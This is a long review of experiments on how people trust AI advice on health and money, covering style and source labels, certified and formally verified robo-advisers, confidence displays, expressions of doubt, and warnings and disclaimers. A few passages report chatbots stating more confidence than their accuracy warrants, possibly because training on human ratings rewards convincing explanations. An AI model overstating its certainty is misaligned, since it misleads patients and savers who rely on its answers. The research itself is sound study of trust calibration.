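The expert style raised trust slightly, although the recommendation was no better. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random expert-style answer would get a higher trust rating than a random AI-style one about 55% of the time. People showed a clearer preference when they saw all three styles side by side, and 47% ranked the expert style first, 29% the online community style and 24% the AI style. The expert style did equally well among people who saw no labels.

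A single trust score can hide differences in what people think of two styles. Participants found the community style clearer and less worrying than the AI style, but thought its source knew less. These opinions roughly cancelled out, so trust in the two styles was about the same.

The preference for the expert style may be partly reasonable, because that style set out trade-offs and longer-term consequences, which can help a reader judge whether a recommendation suits her. The experiment can't show whether the style goes with better recommendations in real life, because every version recommended the same thing. But an LLM can write like a financial planner whether or not its recommendation is sound, so for a saver using a chatbot, a professional style is very weak evidence of quality.

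### Why 75.9% of the variation is not a cause

Kapadia and colleagues also report that a statistical model explained 75.9% of the variation in trust, but this figure doesn't show that they found most of what makes people trust financial advice.

The researchers first predicted trust from the style, the label, the type of decision and how familiar the participant found the scenario, which together explained 11.2% of the variation in trust. When they added the participant's ratings of the same answer, including its clarity, safety, overall quality and its source's knowledge, the model explained 75.9%. Overall quality was by far the strongest predictor.

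A participant who trusts a piece of advice may rate its quality highly because she trusts it. Similarly, a diner's ratings of the food, the service and the whole evening would predict very well how likely she says she is to come back, even if she was in a good mood and rated everything highly, or decided early on that she liked the restaurant and rated the food to match.

Kapadia and colleagues checked whether the links between ratings arose because some people rate everything highly. The links held when they compared each person's ratings of different answers, so generous raters don't fully explain them. But the check can't rule out that participants formed a general impression of each answer and based all their ratings of it on that impression. The researchers describe the links as associations, not evidence of cause.

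Squaring the coefficient for familiarity, another of the participants' own ratings, suggests that it accounts for about 8 of the 11.2 percentage points. That leaves roughly 3 points for the style, the label and the type of decision combined. Because the researchers controlled who saw which style, the experiment gives good evidence that an expert style causes a little more trust, but it doesn't identify what causes most of the variation in trust.

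### Who gives the advice

The expert label had about as large an effect on trust as the expert style, though the estimate is less certain. The label's clearest effect was on how knowledgeable people thought the source was. An AI label made no significant difference compared with no label. The effects of expert style and an expert label seem to add together.

People may not realise that a label has affected them. Only 7% of participants said the source had influenced how they ranked the three styles. Kapadia and colleagues cite several experiments in which people judged identical information differently depending on its supposed source, including one by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) on digital medical advice.

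In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The labels made little difference overall, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they had either of the other labels. The researchers found no such effect for the inaccurate answers.

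This could mean that a doctor's name increases trust only in accurate advice, which would be ideal. But only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on trust in the inaccurate answers. The finding is also somewhat at odds with the German bank study, where customers responded similarly to a banker who used AI and a banker working without it.

How well a label indicates the quality of advice depends on the task and on whether the label is true. The labels in these two experiments could not indicate quality because the researchers assigned them without regard to it. Outside such experiments, a true label helps a patient or saver judge accountability, since a licensed adviser owes them duties that a chatbot does not. It is a weaker guide to accuracy. The German bankers were no more accurate than the AI, and doctors who didn't know the source rated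 GPT-3's answers about as accurate as other doctors' answers. Someone who trusts a human label too much may reject good advice from an AI.

Labels need particular care when both people and AI contribute to advice. Kapadia and colleagues give the example of SoFi, a US financial company whose planners helped evaluate answers from its AI adviser, Coach. A customer who reads that professionals have reviewed an AI adviser might assume that one of them checked the answer she received, when they may only have checked a sample of answers beforehand. Kapadia and colleagues recommend that companies make clear whether an AI generated the advice, a professional reviewed it or a professional wrote it, and who is responsible for it.

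### Who vouches for it

A certificate should be more informative than a tone of voice, because somebody has examined the system. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether people respond to this kind of evidence. (A robo-adviser is an automated service that invests a customer's money.)

The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. They randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers. Three were robo-advisers. The first had no quality assurance, the second had a certificate from TÜV, a German organisation best known for inspecting cars, and the third had *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system behaves in a certain way. The fourth adviser was a certified human.

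Formal verification is stronger than testing. A tester can try a robo-adviser on 10,000 imaginary customers and still miss the one it would treat badly. A proof covers every possible customer. In simplified form, the property to prove might be:

for every customer x, if x is averse to risk, then the portfolio recommended to x is low-risk

If the property is false, the software that attempts the proof can produce a customer for whom the adviser gets it wrong.

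| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser with no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified robo-adviser | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified robo-adviser | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust or the amount people invested. Judging by how widely the answers varied, the proof is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1 points. Its effect on investment is less certain and could plausibly range from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

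Tausch and colleagues suggest that the higher median for the verified adviser might mean assurance affects behaviour without people noticing. Chance is a simpler explanation, because people tended to choose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, and the median could have moved a long way if a few people had chosen differently.

The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better. They rated their understanding at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the robo-adviser with no assurance. The researchers didn't test whether people's understanding actually improved.

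Participants were not obviously wrong to ignore the certificate, since the description said that TÜV had checked the adviser's processes but that this did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. Ignoring the proof is harder to justify, because participants read that it guaranteed correct results. They may not have understood or believed this guarantee, since few people have heard of formal verification and the study explained it only briefly. They also had no real money at stake.

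Even so, people who say they care about credentials may not act on them. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important when looking for a financial adviser. They also cite mixed results from earlier research on seals for websites and AI. One proposed explanation is that a seal helps only if people's trust starts below a certain level.

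Participants responded much more strongly to news of how their investment had done. The researchers told half of them that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the group told of a gain, a very large difference. The participants had some reason to react, because they were told that the adviser's strategy was partly responsible, though the market had also played a part.

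A certificate or proof is evidence only of the qualities it covers. A robo-adviser could provably give every cautious customer a low-risk portfolio and still charge high fees or choose poor funds. People may not notice such limits. In a 1999 study cited by Tausch and colleagues, a seal that covered a website's business and security practices also raised shoppers' expectations of the site's products. Savers should therefore find out what a certificate covers before letting it affect their trust.

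### When a warm manner helps

A warm manner could help people even if it is no guide to the quality of the advice. Many participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms or failed to use correct suggestions, and they might have done better if they had talked to the chatbot for longer. People were also more willing to use the extroverted financial adviser. If an adviser is usually right, a manner that persuades people to listen could help more of them than it harms.

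Suppose a warm manner makes people more likely to follow advice, and does so equally whether the advice is right or wrong. It then helps on average if:

chance the advice is right × benefit of following right advice > chance it is wrong × harm of following wrong advice

The chatbot in the opening example was right about chest symptoms 95% of the time and about pension tax 70% of the time. Warmth would help users who asked about chest symptoms unless wrong advice did more than 19 times as much harm as right advice did good. For pension tax, warmth would help unless wrong advice did more than about 2.3 times as much harm.

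The higher limit doesn't make warmth safer for chest pain. Suppose the woman would have called a doctor, but a friendly chatbot persuades her that she has indigestion. She saves an afternoon if it is right but could die if it is wrong, and dying is far more than 19 times as bad as losing an afternoon. The calculation reverses if she had planned to stay at home and the chatbot persuades her to call an ambulance. A warm manner is therefore most dangerous when it reassures people who would otherwise have sought help.

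The assumption that warmth is equally persuasive for right and wrong advice also needs testing. Liao and Sundar used only false claims, and Kapadia and colleagues never varied the recommendation. The two personalities in the investment study differed in content as well as manner. A better experiment would present the same right and wrong advice in both a warm and a neutral manner and record how often people followed each. If warmth mainly helped people take in good advice, it would lead them to follow right advice more often, but not wrong advice.

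Liao and Sundar see no problem with a friendly manner when an assistant is writing a poem or a joke, but they think it can work against users who need accurate health information. A health chatbot could be warm at some points in a conversation and neutral at others. A friendly tone carries little risk when the chatbot is asking whether a headache came on suddenly, because a fuller answer from the patient should usually improve its advice. It carries more risk when the chatbot is telling her that she can safely wait until Monday.

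## Showing users how confident the system is

A chatbot's stated confidence could be a good guide to whether a particular answer is right, unlike its tone. Suppose the chatbot in the opening example, which is right about pension tax 70% of the time, attaches a percentage to each answer. It gives half its answers 90% and half 50%, and is right at exactly those rates. The saver can accept the 90% answers and look up the rest on the government's website. With only the overall figure of 70%, she would not know which ones to look up.

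Showing a user the chatbot's confidence works only if that confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy on questions like hers, a property called model calibration. Confidence also has to be generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The user has to understand that 50% confidence is a reason to check the answer, and she needs something better than the chatbot's answer to rely on, such as her own knowledge or a reliable website.

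### When trust improves but accuracy doesn't

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test of the idea. They asked 72 people to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each participant made 40 predictions. Each time, they could keep their own prediction or use one from an AI (not an LLM). Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

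People who didn't see the AI's confidence used its predictions about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who did see it used the predictions more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. This was true even when they had to decide, before seeing a prediction, whether to use it. Their trust was better calibrated, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

Both results can be true because the AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI was confident, people had mostly reached the same answer already, but when it wasn't, their own predictions were no better than the AI's. Suppose an AI answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, getting 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, and two people follow it only on the easy ones.

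| Who answers | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI answers everything | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| A person who gets 55% of hard questions right takes those | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| A person who gets 75% of hard questions right takes those | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

Users are right to trust the AI less on hard questions, but this helps only those who answer those questions more accurately than the AI. Less accurate users would do better to follow the AI even when its confidence is low.

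Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them a person's marital status and hiding it from the AI. This made no significant difference, but the AI was almost as accurate without that information, so the advantage was small. With only 36 people on each side of the main comparison, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### Confidence that doesn't reach the user

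An LLM usually answers without giving a percentage for its confidence, but as it writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used these probabilities to measure a model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true".

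In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how well the models' confidence and people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 50% (guessing) to 100% (perfect).

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence |
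|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the models' answers on it.

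Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so participants' expectations may have been reasonable for ordinary questions. The choice of questions would not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

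In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of certainty (unsure, somewhat sure or sure) with three lengths (long, short or no explanation). With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them pick out the right answers.

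Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as those where an unsure model had used unsure wording. For these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might stop noticing it.

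As with the income predictions, matching the wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Showing confidence can still help people who know less than the AI. Participants in these experiments had to choose an answer, but a patient can get medical help if a chatbot is only 80% sure that her chest pain is indigestion, even if she has no better diagnosis. An experiment that only counts right answers would not measure this benefit.

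### A chatbot that admits doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of doubt in AI answers to medical questions. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written that July, half of which were wrong. Half of the answers began with first-person doubt for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with impersonal doubt for another, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

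| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI with no doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

Users' overall accuracy rose by about nine points when the AI expressed doubt in the first person (such as "I'm not sure"). The improvement was smaller when it expressed doubt impersonally, and could be due to chance. Neither group did better than people without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet. However, the AI was wrong far more often than a chatbot usually is, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

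The expressions of doubt helped even though Kim and colleagues had added them at random, so they were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones. They seem to have worked by making people check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. This group may also have become warier in general. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, its participants were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw doubt.

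Expressing doubt at random can also make people less likely to accept correct answers. Within the first-person group, doubt lowered accuracy by about four points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight when the AI was wrong. On these rough figures, adding doubt to an answer helps only if the answer has more than about a 30% chance of being wrong. With impersonal doubt, the loss was 12 points and the gain 15, so the threshold is about 43%. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would therefore do better to express doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong than about all of them.

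People don't always take a system's expression of doubt as a sign that its answer might be wrong. About 55% of the participants who saw the system express doubt thought it had trouble answering the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice. A patient who takes "I'm not sure" for a legal formality may ignore it when the answer is wrong.

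The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, though most people would struggle to say which is more confident. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so the difference between these two may be due to chance.

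Percentages are more precise, but people still have to interpret them. Researchers disagree about whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence. Even experts who see an AI's probabilities may give them the wrong weight, as radiologists did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

### High confidence in wrong answers

If people follow confident advice, they will also follow it when the confidence is misplaced. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them, and could then change their answer. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

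The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. It was misleading on seven, where the AI was highly confident in a wrong answer or only slightly confident in a right one. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels. On those with misleading labels, accuracy rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

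Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but a calibrated AI would still give some misleading labels. If it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, one in ten of those answers is wrong, and the researchers would class the label on each wrong answer as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares labels that are always right with labels that are always wrong, and real confidence scores should fall somewhere in between. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

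Low AI confidence in right answers was especially harmful. Participants who had started with a wrong answer mostly switched to the AI's right answer when its confidence was high, but mostly kept their own when its confidence was low. Those who had started with a right answer usually kept it when the AI was wrong, though they gave it up more often if the AI's confidence was high.

People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so advice with a 40% chance of being right would have been worth following. To use a label such as "slightly confident" well, people would also need to know how often advice with that label is right and how often they are right on their own.

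Companies may have a commercial reason to make their chatbots sound sure. Participants rated highly confident advice 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 1.87 for slightly confident advice. Ratings differed much less between helpful and misleading labels, which averaged 2.21 and 2.09. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a system that expressed doubt in the first person improved people's answers but lowered their desire to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

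### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

An LLM's answer may contain several claims, and one percentage can't show which of them is doubtful. A chatbot might have high confidence that a drug treats an infection but low confidence in the dose. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways to display uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no display of uncertainty.

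More detail didn't make people more careful. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unmarked words seemed safe by comparison. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw the diagram also checked the internet or the provided links less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

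Part of the problem with highlighted words is what they measure. The researchers calculated the uncertainty of each word from the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text in it:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's pieces)

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its uncertainty is about 24%. But this measures how likely the model was to write that word, not whether the claim is true. The uncertainty may be high only because "doctor" and "physician" would both fit, and a false sentence may contain no words with high uncertainty.

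The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because the three displays also used different calculations and different graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method. They also chose not to select answers with accurate uncertainty scores, so more accurate scores might have produced better results.

Other research also casts doubt on whether more visual information helps. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), highlighting uncertain text affected reliance the least of three methods and worsened people's opinions of the system. Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues titled their 2026 paper on visual uncertainty cues *More Is Not Better*. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* cites that paper as an example of researchers now applying trust calibration to LLM advice on personal, legal, medical and scientific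 decisions.

### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A chatbot can show useful confidence only if it can identify its own weak answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models are better at estimating their average error rate than at picking out individual errors. In the studies it reviews, models typically gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time on factual questions, which is much better than guessing but still leaves many confident errors. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but would also have to withhold more than half of its right ones.

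How a chatbot's confidence is measured also affects how reliable it is. The simplest method is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) found that three models that answer questions about images often stated too much confidence when asked. The models' internal probabilities were more reliable, as was a measure of how consistently they gave the same answer.

Ordinary users usually can't see a chatbot's internal probabilities, but they can check its consistency. A saver could ask the same question about her pension in five new conversations. If the answers disagree, at least some must be wrong. If they agree, she has some reason for confidence, but a model that learned an outdated tax rule could give the same wrong answer five times.

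Another option is to combine ratings from several models, as in the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested. The doctors who saw it may have scored higher partly because, unlike most participants in the experiments above, they had the medical knowledge to correct answers they doubted.

Training may explain why LLMs often sound more confident than they are. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this rewards the long, convincing explanations that people prefer. They also suggest that once a model has chosen an answer, it tends to write text that supports that answer. The researchers changed only the models' instructions, although the lead researcher's university announced that LLMs can be trained to help users gauge uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). They recorded each model's answer and confidence, then gave it a second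 prompt for the explanation.

A developer who wanted to train a model to state its confidence accurately could score each answer with a penalty:

penalty = (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.30 if it always reports 100% confidence, 0.25 if it always reports 50%, and 0.21 if it always reports 70%, which is the lowest possible penalty when every answer gets the same figure. The chatbot at the start of this section, which reported 90% for half of its answers and 50% for the rest, would average 0.17. The penalty therefore rewards a model both for being calibrated and for reporting higher confidence in the answers that are more likely to be right. Scoring a model only on how many answers it gets right gives it no such incentive to report uncertainty.

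*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a primary target for training and evaluation, especially in systems that repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help. If a chatbot can move a saver's money as well as advise her, its confidence may determine whether she gets a chance to check its decision.

Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on trivia. A company that wants to show confidence scores for answers about both symptoms and pensions should therefore test each topic separately, using questions written the way its customers write them. A score that is accurate for complete medical cases may be far too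 high for patients who leave out symptoms, as many did in the Oxford trial.

Some financial answers can't be given a meaningful confidence score. A chatbot can be 95% sure of the tax-free allowance, and it can estimate the chance that a fund will lose money next year. But "95% sure" has no clear meaning when a saver asks whether to take her pension now, because the answer depends partly on what she wants. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* suggests that people and AI should work out together what is uncertain in such decisions. The chatbot could state its confidence in the tax rules, give a range for future returns, and ask her how much she could bear to lose.

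## Warning users about what AI gets wrong

Companies rarely show a confidence figure with each answer. More often they display one short warning under every conversation, such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings change how much people trust AI for health information.

Researchers randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. The baseline group of 116 people saw only a short warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four groups first worked through a set of cards about the risks of LLMs. Two of these groups saw risks from a general list, and two saw risks from a list about health. One group of each kind also saw cards on how LLMs work, which explained, for example, that an LLM generates text from probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace.

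Each risk card had the name of a risk, a brief explanation, an example conversation about health and the reason the AI's answer might be inappropriate. In one example, a user says they and their partner are thinking about starting a family, and asks how to prepare. The AI gives advice for "you and your husband", although the user never mentioned a husband. Participants rated how important each card was and said whether they already knew the information on it.

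Everyone then read the same five conversations, in which GPT-5.2 gave answers about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee pain and healthy eating. Afterwards they answered questions about AI assistants in general.

### What the warnings changed

Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who saw the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the cards would trust AI less than a random person from the baseline group about 62% of the time.

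Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks, even though all the example conversations were about health. Explaining how LLMs work had no significant effect, though the results are compatible with a small further drop in trust.

The trust score measures more than how accurate participants think AI is. Its 11 statements also cover whether AI is honest, whether it has the user's interests at heart and whether the participant would give it their address. Someone who read a card about privacy could therefore score lower without changing their view of how often AI is right. However, participants also became less willing to act on AI's advice.

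Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would feel using an LLM and a traditional search engine for five tasks. The table shows how the cards changed their preference for the LLM over search, in standard deviations.

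| Task | Change in preference for the LLM | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Managing daily life with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Mental health support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Companionship | −0.07 | 0.60 |

Companionship was the only task for which people consistently preferred the LLM, whether or not they had seen the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first two tasks depend on facts, while lonely people value a chatbot for being available and not judging them. A card about factual errors therefore gives lonely people little reason to stop using one.

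The shift on medical questions may have been sensible, because people in the Oxford trial were better at naming relevant conditions with their usual methods, mostly search engines, than with LLMs from 2024 or earlier.

### Differences by AI literacy

Before the cards, participants answered two questions about what an LLM does (it predicts the next word) and how to treat its information (check it against other credible sources). In the baseline group, the people who knew the least about LLMs trusted AI the most and were the most confident about when to use it.

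The cards affected these people most. If each right answer makes the same difference, the coefficients Zhou and colleagues report imply roughly the following changes, in points on the five-point scales.

| Right answers | Trust | Confidence in deciding when to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The first row is the least certain, because the reported averages imply that only about 90 people got both questions wrong, including about 20 in the baseline group. The result for trust (*p* = 0.033) is also weak evidence, since the researchers tested at least ten such interactions. The result for confidence (*p* = 0.001) is much stronger.

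Zhou and colleagues treat higher confidence as the goal and conclude that people need some knowledge of AI to make decisions based on a warning. This may be true, but people who know little about LLMs and feel sure about when to rely on them have good reason to become less sure, so some of the lost confidence could be an improvement. The cards also lowered confidence among people who dislike effortful thinking, which is harder to see as a benefit because these people were not necessarily wrong about AI.

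### Lower trust or better calibrated trust

The experiment can't show whether trust became better calibrated, because it didn't compare which AI answers people relied on with which were correct. The woman in the opening example thought her chatbot was right 90% of the time about both chest symptoms and pension tax. If a warning lowered both estimates to 80%, we would need to know the chatbot's accuracy on each subject to tell whether her trust was better calibrated.

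| Subject | True accuracy | Error before the warning | Error after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest symptoms | 95% | 5 points too low | 15 points too low |
| Pension tax | 70% | 20 points too high | 10 points too high |
| Average size of error | | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

She now trusts the AI less, but her estimates of its accuracy are no better on average. She still has no reason to check the tax answer more carefully than the medical one, and she is more likely to ignore good advice about her chest.

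*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) compared how much people relied on AI advice with how accurate it was. The 131 participants sorted images, such as real and AI-generated photographs, first without help and later with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice, and gave the rest neutral instructions. For part of the experiment, they made the advice much less accurate.

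The sceptical group's final answers matched wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 46% in the other group, and right advice 85% of the time, compared with 86%. In a more sensitive analysis that accounted for how well each person had done without help, the sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice. Any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

A single instruction at the start may be too weak. Peters and Scharlau note that another study found less overreliance when a disclaimer stayed on screen throughout (the next section compares disclaimers with other methods). Their own participants may also have been unable to act on the instruction, if they couldn't judge an image for themselves. And sorting images for a small bonus is very different from deciding whether to go to hospital.

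### Telling people what to do

Researchers who study health warnings have long distinguished between convincing people of a risk and helping them respond to it. In the *extended parallel process model*, a theory from 1992, people judge how serious a threat is and whether they can do anything effective about it. Those who accept the threat but see no useful response tend to avoid the subject. A meta-analysis of 127 papers, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that appeals to fear generally work, and work better when they also tell people how to respond.

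A smoker who reads a health warning knows that the response is to quit, but a user who reads "AI can make mistakes" still has to work out which answers are likely to be wrong and how to check them. Many participants who had seen the cards wrote that they should be cautious and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One wrote that the unreliability of LLMs "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

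This could explain why the cards lowered trust without raising confidence, but it is still a guess, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare cards that recommended an action with cards that didn't. They propose that a warning explain why a particular kind of question is hard for the system, and point to other sources or say when to see a professional. For the pension question, the warning might say that the tax-free allowance could have changed since the model was trained, and link to the government's page. The saver would then know which part of the answer to doubt and could check it quickly.

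In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) also recommend pairing a disclaimer with an action. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, about 15 chatbot answers to health questions. Seven of the answers carried a disclaimer, and for those, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for an answer about a rash to 89% for one about heartburn.

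The heartburn answer said heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. Since 77% of participants disagreed that this advice was accurate, the advice probably did more than the disclaimer to make them want a second opinion. The study can't separate the two effects, because the answers with disclaimers differed in other ways from those without. Denecke and Gabarron prefer the kind of warning in which a chatbot first tells someone with chest pain to call emergency services at once, then adds that its advice doesn't replace medical care.

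### How often chatbots add medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model said explicitly that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor didn't count.

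| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later averages combine very different rates. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Across all the models, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety (2.5%), where a mistake can do serious harm.

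A more recent test gives a higher figure. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models and used an LLM to classify them. In 11% of the answers, the model said it was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The figure was 14% when a patient or family member seemed to be asking. Twenty-one models included such a statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. There was no clear trend from older to newer models.

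The 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have come back since 2025, because the two studies asked different questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was in both studies, gave a disclaimer in 81% of its mental health answers in the earlier one but in only 12% of its answers to patients in the later one. The decline that Sharma and colleagues found is more convincing because they gave every model the same questions, but its size might have been very different with other questions.

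Both studies also sent their questions directly to the models, not through the companies' apps, so they missed any warning that an app displays around the conversation, such as the one the baseline group saw in the risk-card experiment.

Chatbots recommend professional help far more often than they disclaim expertise. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, 95% of answers to patients and family members recommended such help, though the true figure may be somewhat lower because human coders found this advice less often than the LLM did. The advice gives users something to do, but because it appears in nearly every answer, they can't use it to judge which problems most need a doctor. A patient who has read it under answers about mild stress may skip over it when she asks about something dangerous.

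Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimers seems more useful than putting one in every answer. They also found that models that were better at interpreting medical images included fewer disclaimers with their interpretations. If the same holds for written answers, some of the decline in disclaimers may reflect better models, though a model can become more accurate overall and still need a warning on the questions it handles badly.

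### Disclaimers on financial advice

Researchers have tested warnings on financial information much less than those on health information. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. The finance version read "This is general information, not financial advice."

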